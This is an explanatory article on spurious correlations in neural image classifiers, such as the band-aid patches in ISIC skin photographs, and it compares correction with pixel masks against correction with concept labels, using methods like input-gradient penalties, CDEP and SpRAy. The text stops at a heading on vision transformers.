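# Masks or Concept Labels: Choosing the Annotation to Correct a Spurious Correlation in a Neural Network

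## Spurious correlations and the two ways to annotate them

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in a model's training data between the label the model should predict and a feature irrelevant to the task. Neural networks easily learn to rely on such features. One network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markings that differed between hospitals, and another recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes both cases and notes that separate research communities study the problem under different names, including shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect. The latter is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

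Researchers who correct such networks often use "bias" to mean the reliance on one misleading feature, or the feature itself. This meaning is narrower than the one used in debates about fairness, and it includes reliance that treats nobody unfairly, such as reliance on a copyright tag.

To remove a bias, a developer has to specify which feature the network should ignore, because the training labels don't include that information. The two common ways are to draw a mask on each input showing where the feature is, or to give each input a yes/no label for whether the feature is present. The choice affects how much work the correction takes. It also affects which biases can be corrected, because some misleading features can't be outlined in an image.

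### Band-aids beside benign lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions with their diagnoses, and developers use them to train networks that tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Many of the photographs show a brightly coloured patch next to the lesion. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe the patches as band-aids, while Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, take them to be colour calibration charts. Neither object has any bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous. Nauta and colleagues found patches in 46% of the benign images (8,973 of 19,298) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

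Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its average error on the training images, and the network can learn to use any feature that lowers this error. The rule "patch, therefore benign" is correct for all 8,973 photographs with a patch, about 41% of the collection. It is also easy to learn. Delzer and Bender describe a simplicity bias in neural networks: when several cues predict the label, the network tends to rely on simple ones, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks, at the expense of complex ones that matter. A patch of flat, vivid colour is a simpler cue than a lesion's border or pigment. The lesion is the *task evidence* here, meaning the part or property of the input that ought to decide the prediction.

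Ordinary testing hides the problem because developers usually test on a random share of the same collection, where the patches also appear beside benign lesions. In the experiment of Nauta and colleagues, the network correctly classified 99.9% of the benign test photographs with patches. When they used a second network to paint skin over the patches, the figure fell to 78.8%, so the classifier had relied partly on the patches but had also learned something about lesions. Pasting patches into malignant photographs did far more harm, reducing the share of lesions recognised as malignant from 88.6% to 19.1%. Painting plain skin over the same spots caused no comparable drop, so it is unlikely that the patches had simply covered something important. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) reports the same pattern in other networks.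 Those trained on biased data reacted most strongly to patches blended into melanoma images, while those trained on photographs without patches ignored them.

Nauta and colleagues had to paste the patches in because the collection contains no malignant lesion with a patch, so a test on the original images could not have exposed the failure. A proper test therefore measures both *clean accuracy*, which is accuracy on test inputs without the misleading feature, and *biased accuracy*, which is accuracy on test inputs of any class that contain it.

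### A mask and a label for the same photograph

Suppose a photograph of a benign skin lesion has a band-aid in its lower left corner. A mask, or input-level annotation, is a grid of the same size as the photograph, with a 1 at every pixel of the band-aid and a 0 everywhere else. The 1s mark the pixels the network should not use. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, the grid has 50,176 entries, so an annotator outlines the region or a program finds it, instead of someone filling in each entry by hand. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used a program to split each ISIC photograph into segments and kept the segments whose colour clearly differed from a typical light skin tone. For a text, the mask covers words instead of pixels.

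For the same photograph, a concept label, or concept-level annotation, records only that a band-aid is present, not its location, size or colour. One label is useless on its own. Labels become useful when an annotator has labelled a set of photographs that contain band-aids and another set that don't, because a calculation on the network's internal activity can then find how the two sets differ.

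The photograph keeps its class label, benign, with either kind of annotation. Masks also provide concept labels, since a mask with at least one 1 in it means that the band-aid is present. Getting masks from concept labels takes further computation and is possible only when the feature has a specific location in the image.

### Inside the network

A concept label has no link to particular pixels, so a correction that uses it has to act further inside the network. A network computes its output layer by layer, and one can cut it in two at any inner layer:

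f(x) = head(a(x))

Here x is the photograph. The *feature extractor* a consists of all layers up to the cut and turns the photograph into a list of m numbers, its *latent activations*. The latent space is the space of all such lists. The *head* consists of the remaining layers, which turn the latent activations into a prediction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, make the cut at the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for patterns) because they think the activations there most likely keep different features apart.

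A *concept direction*, also called a Concept Activation Vector (CAV), is a vector h in latent space that represents a feature. Ideally, moving a photograph's activations along the band-aid direction has the same effect on the head as sticking a band-aid next to the lesion.

An invented network with only two latent activations illustrates this. The first, a₁, rises with patches of vivid colour, and the second, a₂, rises with irregular lesion borders. The head computes a "benign" score of 2a₁ − 3a₂. The band-aid direction is then (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 along it raises the benign score by 0.2, although the lesion has not changed. The score's dependence on a₁ is the bias, and a correction should remove it without changing the −3 weight on a₂.

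Two kinds of gradient measure such dependence in real networks. The *input gradient* has one entry for each input value, showing how much the output changes when that value changes slightly. It has the same shape as the photograph, so laying the mask over it shows how sensitive the prediction is to the band-aid's pixels. The *latent gradient* does the same for the latent activations. In the invented network it is (2, −3). Multiplying it entry by entry with the direction (1, 0) and adding the results gives 2, the sensitivity of the prediction to the band-aid as a concept, wherever it appears in the picture. One family of methods pushes the input gradient towards zero inside the mask, and another pushes the latent gradient towards zero along the concept direction.

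A *heatmap* is a picture showing how much each pixel contributed to one prediction, according to an explanation method. Rieger and colleagues found that the heatmaps of an uncorrected skin classifier highlighted the coloured patches. A heatmap can look like a mask, but a program computes the heatmap from the network's behaviour, whereas a mask marks what someone has judged the network should ignore. Some explanation methods use the input gradient directly, but a heatmap may also differ from it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, point out that the input gradient can be too small to be informative for inputs far from the boundary between two classes.

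### Biases with and without a location

The band-aid is a *localised bias* because its feature occupies a region that an annotator can outline without covering the task evidence. A *non-local bias* has a feature that is spread over the whole input or lies in the same pixels as the task evidence. Brightness is the simplest example. Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays from a single class in a dataset for estimating bone age, so the network could rely on brightness instead of bones. Hospitals can produce the same effect unintentionally, because different scanners slightly shift colour or brightness, as Pahde and colleagues note. A mask for such a shift would have to cover every pixel, including the bones, and would leave the network nothing to use. A concept label marking the image as brightened is no harder to write than one marking a band-aid.

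The same bias can be localised in one photograph but not in another, depending on where the feature falls relative to the task evidence. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into 492 photographs of malignant lesions, they had to discard 131 because the patch overlapped the lesion. A mask around one of those patches would have hidden part of what a doctor needs to see.

Concept directions have a similar weakness in latent space. A network may represent a misleading feature and a valid one with partly the same activations. Pahde and colleagues give the example of colour patterns that indicate a lesion and natural variation in skin tone. If the direction computed for the band-aid in the invented network had a component along a₂, suppressing it would also disturb the response to lesion borders. This loss of valid features when a bias is removed is called *collateral damage*. Either kind of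 annotation can cause it, masks through an overlap in the image and concept labels through an overlap in the activations.

### Correcting a trained network or training it again

The most obvious way to correct for the band-aids is to clean the data and retrain from scratch. Deleting every photograph with a patch would remove 8,973 images, nearly half of the benign ones. Painting skin over the patches keeps the images but also requires masks. Nauta and colleagues used the masks made by Rieger and colleagues, but enlarged them because some did not cover the whole patch, and the painting network could have restored it from the visible edge. Their retrained classifier depended less on patches, but inserting patches into malignant photographs still caused errors fairly often, perhaps because the training data no longer contained any.

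The alternative is to start from the biased network and change it. *Fine-tuning* briefly continues the training with an added penalty for using the misleading feature. Dreyer and colleagues do this for ten epochs, or ten passes through the training data. *Editing* changes the network's computation without further training, for instance by removing the band-aid component from the latent activations each time the network makes a prediction.

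Pahde and colleagues prefer these options for practical reasons. Retraining can take a lot of computation and requires the full training set, which whoever inherits a model may not have. Removing data can discard useful information along with the bias. A developer who checks a model regularly may also find a band-aid, then a ruler, then a skin marker, and would have to retrain each time. How much this matters depends on the job. Nauta and colleagues trained only the last layers of a ready-made network, for ten epochs, so their retraining was about as short as the fine-tuning that would replace it. Cleaning the data also works for any type of model, whereas the gradient penalties require computable gradients.

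### How the methods developed

The mask route came first, in 2017, when Ross and colleagues attached a binary mask to training inputs and penalised the input gradient inside it. Two years later Rieger and colleagues applied a related penalty, with a different measure of pixel importance, to the ISIC patches. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans* (2022), first posted in 2019, Anders, Weber and colleagues moved the correction into latent space with Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which needs only a yes/no label per image. In 2023 Dreyer and colleagues combined the gradient penalty with latent-space correction by penalising the latent gradient along the concept direction. The same year *Reveal to Revise* (2023) set out a procedure that fits a direction from labelled images, uses it to locate the feature within each image, and then corrects the network with either the direction or the resulting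 masks. Pahde and colleagues extended this procedure in 2025 to semi-automatic annotation for both routes. A program ranks images by how strongly their activations point along the direction, a person checks the top-ranked images, and a heatmap computed for the direction serves as a draft mask. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses the ISIC patches to compare a new correction method with plain fine-tuning and a variant of ClArC.

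## Finding out whether a bias has a location

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a misleading feature needs to know where the feature lies before paying for annotation. Outlining regions by hand is wasted work if the feature is a slight brightening of the whole image. A few example images are often enough to tell, but some features are borderline and others are invisible.

### Four groups of misleading features

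Separate objects, such as band-aids and rulers in skin photographs, are the easiest to recognise. Pahde and colleagues describe two more from other medical collections. Pacemakers appear more often in chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and insertion tubes appear mainly in images of the digestive tract that show no disease. A bias can also have a location in a time series. The same researchers added a constant high value to the first second of one channel in recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs), and an annotator can mark that second as easily as a rectangle in a picture.

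Some marks overlap the task evidence, as a hair or a dermatologist's ink line may when it runs across the lesion. The overlap can also be complete. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that sort celebrity portraits into blond and not blond, where the misleading feature is gender. One cue the networks seem to use is the length or shape of the hair, which lies in the same pixels as its colour.

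Other features, such as a shift in brightness, a tint or an overall blur, change the whole input. Delzer and Bender mention networks that "detected" cancer from the staining typical of a particular laboratory or scanner. The stain colours the same tissue that a pathologist would examine.

The last group is invisible to the eye. An image file usually stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255 in eight binary digits, and changing the last digit (the least significant bit) changes the value by only 1. Anyone can therefore hide text in these last digits without visibly altering the picture. A 1,000-character message needs 8,000 of them, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If every image of one class carried the same message, a network could in principle learn to recognise the class by it. This example is contrived, but cameras and file formats can leave equally faint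 traces.

### Three questions to ask before annotating

Each part of the definition of a localised bias yields a question that a developer can try out on a handful of images.

To test whether a bias has a location, a developer can ask two people to outline it independently in the same twenty images, then divide the area both marked by the area at least one of them marked. For a band-aid, the result should be close to 1. For a tint, it could be lower, because one annotator might outline the whole photograph and the other only the part where the colour is strongest. Even when the annotators agree, the network may respond to a different part of the image. Pahde and colleagues inserted a black surround, like the view through a microscope, into skin photographs. A person would mark the whole black area, but the networks responded mostly to its circular edge.

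**Does the outline leave the task evidence uncovered?** Answering this requires someone who knows the task. For a network that should be judging the size of the heart, a mask over the body of a pacemaker is harmless. The pacemaker's wires run into the heart, so a mask that includes them covers some of the evidence, even though the pacemaker looks like a clearly separate object.

A developer can test whether altering only the outlined pixels removes the feature by editing them and watching the prediction. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test on the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier that isn't a neural network. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs considerably weakened the "horse" prediction,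 and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag barely changed the predictions of a neural network trained for the same task. If an edit has no effect, either the model doesn't rely on the feature or the feature extends beyond the outline.

| Feature | Same outline from two annotators? | Task evidence left uncovered? | Does altering only the outlined pixels remove it? |
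|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid beside a lesion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ink line across a lesion | Yes | No | Yes, along with part of the lesion |
| Hair length, when the task is hair colour | Roughly | No | Only by changing the hair itself |
| Brightened X-ray | Only if both outline the whole image | No | Only by altering every pixel |
| Blurred background behind a sharp hand | Yes, once they have noticed the blur | Yes | Yes |
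| Message in the last binary digits | No, because they see nothing | No outline to judge | No outline, but a program can clear the last digits everywhere |

Three yeses mean that masks are an option.

For features that cover the whole input, a developer can also examine the data without a network. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) shrinks each photograph to a grid of 8 by 8 pixels, which keeps its rough colours and little else. It then estimates how strongly these colours correlate with the gender of the person shown. A similar reduction isolates lighting. In three of the benchmarks, lighting predicted gender barely better than chance, while objects had the strongest link of the features examined. Such a check shows that a correlation exists in the data, but a network trained on that data may still ignore it. The check also needs care where colour is itself evidence, as it is in skin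 lesions.

### Grouping heatmaps to find unknown features

All of this presupposes that the developer already suspects a particular feature. When there is no suspect, someone could look through heatmaps one at a time, but this is slow for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by their heatmaps so that a person has to inspect only the groups. It works as follows:

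1. Choose one class and compute a heatmap for each of its images. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a share of it. The shares, called relevances, add up to the score.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a coarse resolution to save computation. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applies the method to brain scans, reduces both scans and heatmaps to a resolution of 2 millimetres.
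3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to one another, link similar ones in a graph, and compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links. If the heatmaps form k groups without any links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If a few weak links remain, k eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is clearly larger.
4. Use this jump, the eigengap, to choose the number of groups, and average the heatmaps within each.
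5. Plot the heatmaps as points on a plane, with similar ones close together, and have a person decide what each group has in common and whether it is a valid reason for the prediction.

Anders and colleagues also use the eigengap to rank classes, so that a person can begin with those in which the model's strategies are most clearly distinct.

SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the horse photographs into four groups. One group centred on a horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and the remaining two on the copyright tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. SpRAy also revealed a bias in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of pictures to make them square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes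 by hand.

Both discoveries involved features that appear in a fixed position. The tag probably split into two groups because it lands on different pixels in upright and wide pictures. Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel can't match the same object in two places. If a ruler covers one pixel of a four-pixel image, the heatmap is (1, 0, 0, 0) when the ruler is at the left edge and (0, 0, 0, 1) when it is at the right. The cosine similarity of the two is zero, as low as for two images with nothing in common. SpRAy on input heatmaps is therefore even more restricted than masks, because an annotator can outline a ruler wherever it lies.

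### Grouping by what happens inside the network

LRP also assigns relevances to the latent activations on its way back to the pixels, and these can replace the heatmaps in the clustering. In a convolutional network, the activations at an inner layer form channels, each of which responds to a pattern wherever it appears in the image. Keeping only the highest relevance in each channel discards the position. Suppose one channel responds to rulers and another to lesion borders. The ruler at the left edge and the ruler at the right edge may then both give (0.9, 0.1), so their similarity is 1.

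Pahde and colleagues compared SpRAy on input heatmaps with SpRAy on latent relevances from a late layer, using a network trained on ISIC photographs. They used only melanoma images, because a mixture of classes tends to produce one group per class. With input heatmaps, SpRAy isolated the images with the black microscope surround, which always lies around the edge, but images with rulers were scattered across the plot. With latent relevances, the ruler images and the microscope images each formed their own group. The same approach found band-aids among benign moles, and light reflections and skin markers among another kind of benign growth.

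Another method is to compare channels instead of images, checking which ones the network uses in similar ways and then looking at the images that most strongly activate the unusual ones. For melanoma, this revealed one group of channels that responded to rulers and another that responded to a bluish tint. A tint has no outline, so a search inside the network can find features that a mask can't describe.

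The map of channels doesn't reliably reveal a bias. Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts and trained a network on the resulting dataset. No group stood out in the map, and the example pictures for the relevant channels didn't make the brightness apparent. SpRAy on latent relevances showed a clear group of brightened images. Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations (PCX), which models the latent relevances as a mixture of several typical patterns, also had one pattern that matched them. Pacemakers showed up in both the map of channels and latent SpRAy, but not clearly in PCX.

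These methods mostly look for outliers, so they also have difficulty with very common features. When half of the ECGs in one class contained the artificial signal, they formed a coherent group in the plot that didn't stand out as unusual. PCX handled this better, with one typical pattern that covered exactly half of the test recordings. Very rare features are also a problem. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label images when some combinations of class and feature had very few examples, and report that it had trouble with this imbalance and with complex features. Still, they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

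A person still has to interpret every group, because an unusual strategy may be medically valid. The images in a confirmed group can then serve as the first examples for a concept direction, which helps find more such images.

### What happens when nobody knows the feature

Pahde and colleagues had inserted the brightness and the microscope surround themselves, so they knew what to look for in the plots. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined how explanation methods perform without that knowledge in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted three features in images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blur applied to the background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds.

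To check whether a network relied on a planted feature, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the feature's class. They classified networks as biased if predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every feature. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network, including four kinds of heatmap.

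The researchers scored each heatmap by its structural similarity to an ideal heatmap that marks only the planted feature. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and they considered 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity. For biased networks and images with the tag, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across tasks and methods. For the blur, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Yet this blur covers only the background, so it has a region and passes all three questions above. A feature can therefore have a location and still not show up clearly in a heatmap.

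The good scores for the tag also call for caution, because heatmaps of normal networks, which didn't rely on the tag, still scored 0.41 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal heatmap. A possible reason, from *Feature salience* (2026), is that heatmaps may highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. If so, a bright spot over a tag is weak evidence of a bias until someone removes the tag and checks whether the prediction changes.

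Concept directions didn't solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested them with TCAV, which measures how often a small step along a concept direction would raise the score of a class. Given example images of the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the reliance on them, but it had difficulty with the blur even when given examples. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, and when the researchers tested only anatomical ones, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the scores of biased and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

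ACE, an automatic method for finding concepts, also depends on outlining the feature. It cuts images into segments and groups similar ones, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group saw heatmaps, one saw TCAV scores, one saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. Among people who hadn't been warned about possible misleading features, the median rating of the biased classifier was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without any, so no group clearly rejected it. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. About half of the participants had little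 or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test the clustering of latent relevances, so their results don't rule that method out. Their participants looked at explanations of individual predictions or of concepts chosen in advance, whereas SpRAy compares a whole collection that includes biased images. There is still no comparable test in which the people reading the clusters don't know what bias someone has planted.

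### Searching for directions without concept labels

Vitry and colleagues' method produces candidate directions without anyone naming a feature first. It needs a trained network and a set of images with ordinary class labels, and it leaves the network unchanged. One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land.

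The method first takes the images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into patches, and records the patches' latent activations. It then looks for a small number of concept vectors, ten for Waterbirds, whose non-negative weighted sums approximate the activations of any patch. One vector may represent bird features and another open sea.

To find out which vectors represent a bias, the method uses the network's mistakes. For each misclassified image it changes the activations a by one step that makes the correct class more likely:

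a′ = a − d ∇L(a)

Here L is the error of the prediction, ∇L(a) is its gradient with respect to the activations, and d is the size of the step. When the network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the image already has the features of a waterbird, so the step tends to add the missing sea. When the network mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step tends to remove the sea. The bias score of a concept is the average of two net shares: the share of missed members of the class in which the step switches the concept on, and the share of images wrongly assigned to the class in which it switches the concept off. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with a score above 0.55 as biased.

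They tested the result by removing the flagged concepts from the activations and measuring worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and misleading feature that the network handles worst. On Waterbirds it rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave 43.7%. On the celebrity portraits it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the flagged concepts correlated only weakly with gender (0.16 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). Vitry and colleagues attribute this weak correlation to the patches. They say gender is spread over many parts of a face, so the method finds fragments such as lips, eye make-up or hair length instead of a single direction for gender.

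On coloured handwritten digits, the method identified colour well, but the correction failed. Worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the search, probably because colour and digit shape share activations, so removing one damages the other. The threshold also produced false alarms in networks trained on digits without a colour bias. The method flagged one or two concepts on average in these networks, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%.

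The search works best when the network makes enough mistakes to analyse, and the images must include the misleading feature. Vitry and colleagues didn't test a uniform change such as brightness. Methods that retrain all or part of a network with labels for the misleading feature score much higher, at 91.4% and 92.9% on Waterbirds, although those figures come from a larger network. Vitry and colleagues suggest using their method as a first diagnosis, before a developer decides whether retraining is worthwhile.

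## Correcting a model with masks

When a misleading feature has a location, a developer can use masks to train the network to ignore it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose training images that contain the feature, such as benign photographs with a band-aid. Images without it need no mask.
2. Draw a mask over the feature in each of these images.
3. Add a penalty to the training loss that grows when the prediction depends on the masked pixels.
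4. Set the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary training error.
5. Fine-tune the biased network with the new loss, and include some masked images in every batch, the small set of images from which training computes one update.

Making the masks takes most of the human work. *LVLM Aided Alignment of Task Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, 2026) objects that feedback on individual images takes too much time from specialists such as doctors. The methods differ mainly in the third step, because there are several ways to measure how much a prediction depends on a group of pixels.

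### The input-gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues measure this dependence with the input gradient. Their loss has three terms:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual training error of a classifier. For image n, ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The term is small when the network gives high probabilities to the correct classes.

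The second term is the penalty. Here xₙᵢ is the value of pixel i in image n, and Aₙᵢ is the mask's entry for that pixel. The derivative measures how much the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes changes when the pixel changes slightly. Multiplying by the mask removes every pixel outside it, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. An image without a mask has only zeros in A, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

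The third term keeps the network's parameters θⱼ small, a common precaution against overfitting. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

The logarithm helps with images that the network classifies confidently. Suppose a two-class network gives a photograph a 99% probability of being benign, and its benign score (the number it converts into that probability) rises by 2 when a band-aid pixel rises by 1. The probability can hardly rise further, so its gradient at that pixel is only about 0.02. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities is −1.96, close in size to the score's rise of 2, so the penalty still has an effect. Ross and colleagues also found that the logarithmic version worked best in practice.

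A loss could instead reward large gradients on the lesion, but nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They should often be small, because a slight change to an obviously malignant lesion shouldn't alter the diagnosis. The gradients on a band-aid should be zero, because no change to it should affect the diagnosis, so a loss can penalize any gradient there. However, this penalty doesn't specify what the network should use in place of the band-aid.

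The penalty also leaves the band-aid in the picture. Ross and colleagues prefer this to deleting the marked pixels because people draw masks imprecisely. With a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked pixel if doing so reduces the training error enough.

### Tests on grey swatches and coloured squares

To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a 4 by 4 pixel grey swatch in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the swatch's shade is 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 0 comes with a white swatch and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade is random.

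A small network with two hidden layers classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers trained it with masks over the swatches, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reaches on ordinary digits. Every test image still contained a swatch, usually in another digit's shade, so the network must have largely stopped relying on the swatches. Rieger and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network, and the same penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%.

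Masks also work for tables of numbers. Ross and colleagues combined measurements of breast tumours with four measurements of iris flowers, which they chose so that the flower data also predicted the diagnosis. Average test accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower data from the test set. After training with masks over those four columns, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

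A third dataset shows how many masks the method needs. Each image is a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares and belongs to one of two classes. In the first class, the four corners share one colour and the three middle squares of the top row all differ in colour. Neither is true in the second class. A network can therefore classify the images by either rule, and without masks it always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the dataset. With fewer masks or a weaker penalty, the network used a mixture of the two.

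Fifty masked images were enough when every batch included some of them. A batch held 256 of roughly 20,000 images, so if the 50 had been spread at random, a batch would have contained 0.64 of them on average. About half of the batches would have contained none, and their updates would have involved no penalty. A developer with few masks can therefore gain a lot by making sure that every batch includes some masked images.

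Ross and colleagues also tried to work without human masks. They masked the pixels where a first network had its largest input gradients and trained a second network, which had to use other evidence. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored normal accuracy. But the procedure blocks valid features as readily as misleading ones, so an expert still has to decide which of the resulting networks to keep.

### Other ways to measure dependence on the masked pixels

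The input gradient measures how a network's output responds to very small changes in the input, but removing a band-aid is a large change. Suppose a network's benign score is the smaller of 5v and 1, where v is the vividness of a band-aid, from 0 (absent) to 1. At v = 1, making the band-aid slightly paler leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero. The input-gradient penalty is therefore also zero, even though the network relies completely on the band-aid and removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0.

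*Expected gradients* reduce this problem by computing the gradient at random points between the photograph and other images from the dataset. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the two images and averages the results. In the example, a comparison with an image without a patch gives an average of 1, the full effect of the patch. In the Decoy MNIST test by Rieger and colleagues, penalising expected gradients gave 97.8% accuracy. They couldn't include the method in their skin-cancer experiment because it trained too slowly and needed too much memory.

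Another variant penalises the heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method that weights the channels of a late convolutional layer by their influence on the class score and sums them. The heatmap is coarse and must be enlarged to the image's size, so its values may spread across the border between a patch and the lesion beside it.

Rieger and colleagues use *contextual decomposition*, which follows the marked pixels forward through the network. At each layer it splits the activations into a part that comes from the marked pixels and a part that comes from everything else. At the output, the two parts add up to the class scores g(x):

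g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

Here β is the contribution of the marked pixels. Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) rescales β and penalises its distance from a target that the developer chooses. For a band-aid, the target is zero.

CDEP works forwards through the network, so it needs less computation than a gradient penalty. Reducing a gradient penalty requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which Rieger and colleagues say more than doubles the memory required. CDEP needs only a small, constant amount of extra memory, and it also speeds up fine-tuning when a developer adjusts only the last layers.

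Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on the ISIC skin photographs. They used a network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects and trained only its last layers. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malignant lesions the network finds with the share of its "malignant" predictions that are correct. On test photographs without patches, the F1 score was 0.56 before correction and 0.61 with CDEP. Leaving all photographs with patches out of the training data instead gave 0.59. CDEP's advantage over this simple alternative is small, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

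The input-gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients can make it harder for a network to learn relevant features, but memory limited them to batches of 16 images, a higher learning rate made the loss undefined, and they couldn't try many settings.

CDEP was also tested on film reviews. The researchers planted words that gave away whether a review was positive or negative, then penalised the contribution of those words to the model's prediction. When the planted words were "he" and "she", accuracy on unbiased test sentences containing these pronouns rose from 64.2% to 78.0%. With "the" and "a", it rose from 57.8% to 68.2%.

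### Six correction methods on digits, clothes and skin

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods that use masks. Four penalise the model for depending on the masked pixels. HINT instead rewards high Grad-CAM values on the object, so its masks mark the pixels the model should use. The counterexample method adds copies of the training images in which random values replace the misleading pixels.

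The experiments used Decoy MNIST, Decoy FashionMNIST (a version with pictures of clothes), and ISIC photographs from 2019. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy FashionMNIST | ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM heatmaps | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
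| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

Without swatches in the data, the networks reached 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothes, so the input-gradient penalty removed practically all the damage. HINT had no effect on accuracy for clothes. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right evidence wasn't enough to overcome the swatch's influence.

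No method improved accuracy on the skin photographs. Most changed it by less than one percentage point, but the penalty on influence functions, which requires computationally demanding second derivatives, lowered it by eight. Friedrich and colleagues infer from the overall pattern that the methods may work less well on more complex data.

The choice of test images offers another explanation. The ISIC test set excluded all photographs with patches, so the rule "patch, therefore benign" never applied, and unlearning it could do little to improve a network's test results. In the decoy datasets, every test image contained a swatch, and its shade was usually misleading. Neither this study nor the skin-cancer experiment with CDEP tested images with patches beside malignant lesions, and the ISIC collection has no such images.

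Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether masks can correct a network that is already biased. They trained networks on the decoy data for 50 epochs before switching on each correction. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and the penalty on influence functions. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose, so an early drop is not by itself a reason to stop fine-tuning.

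### Masks of object parts for vision transformers

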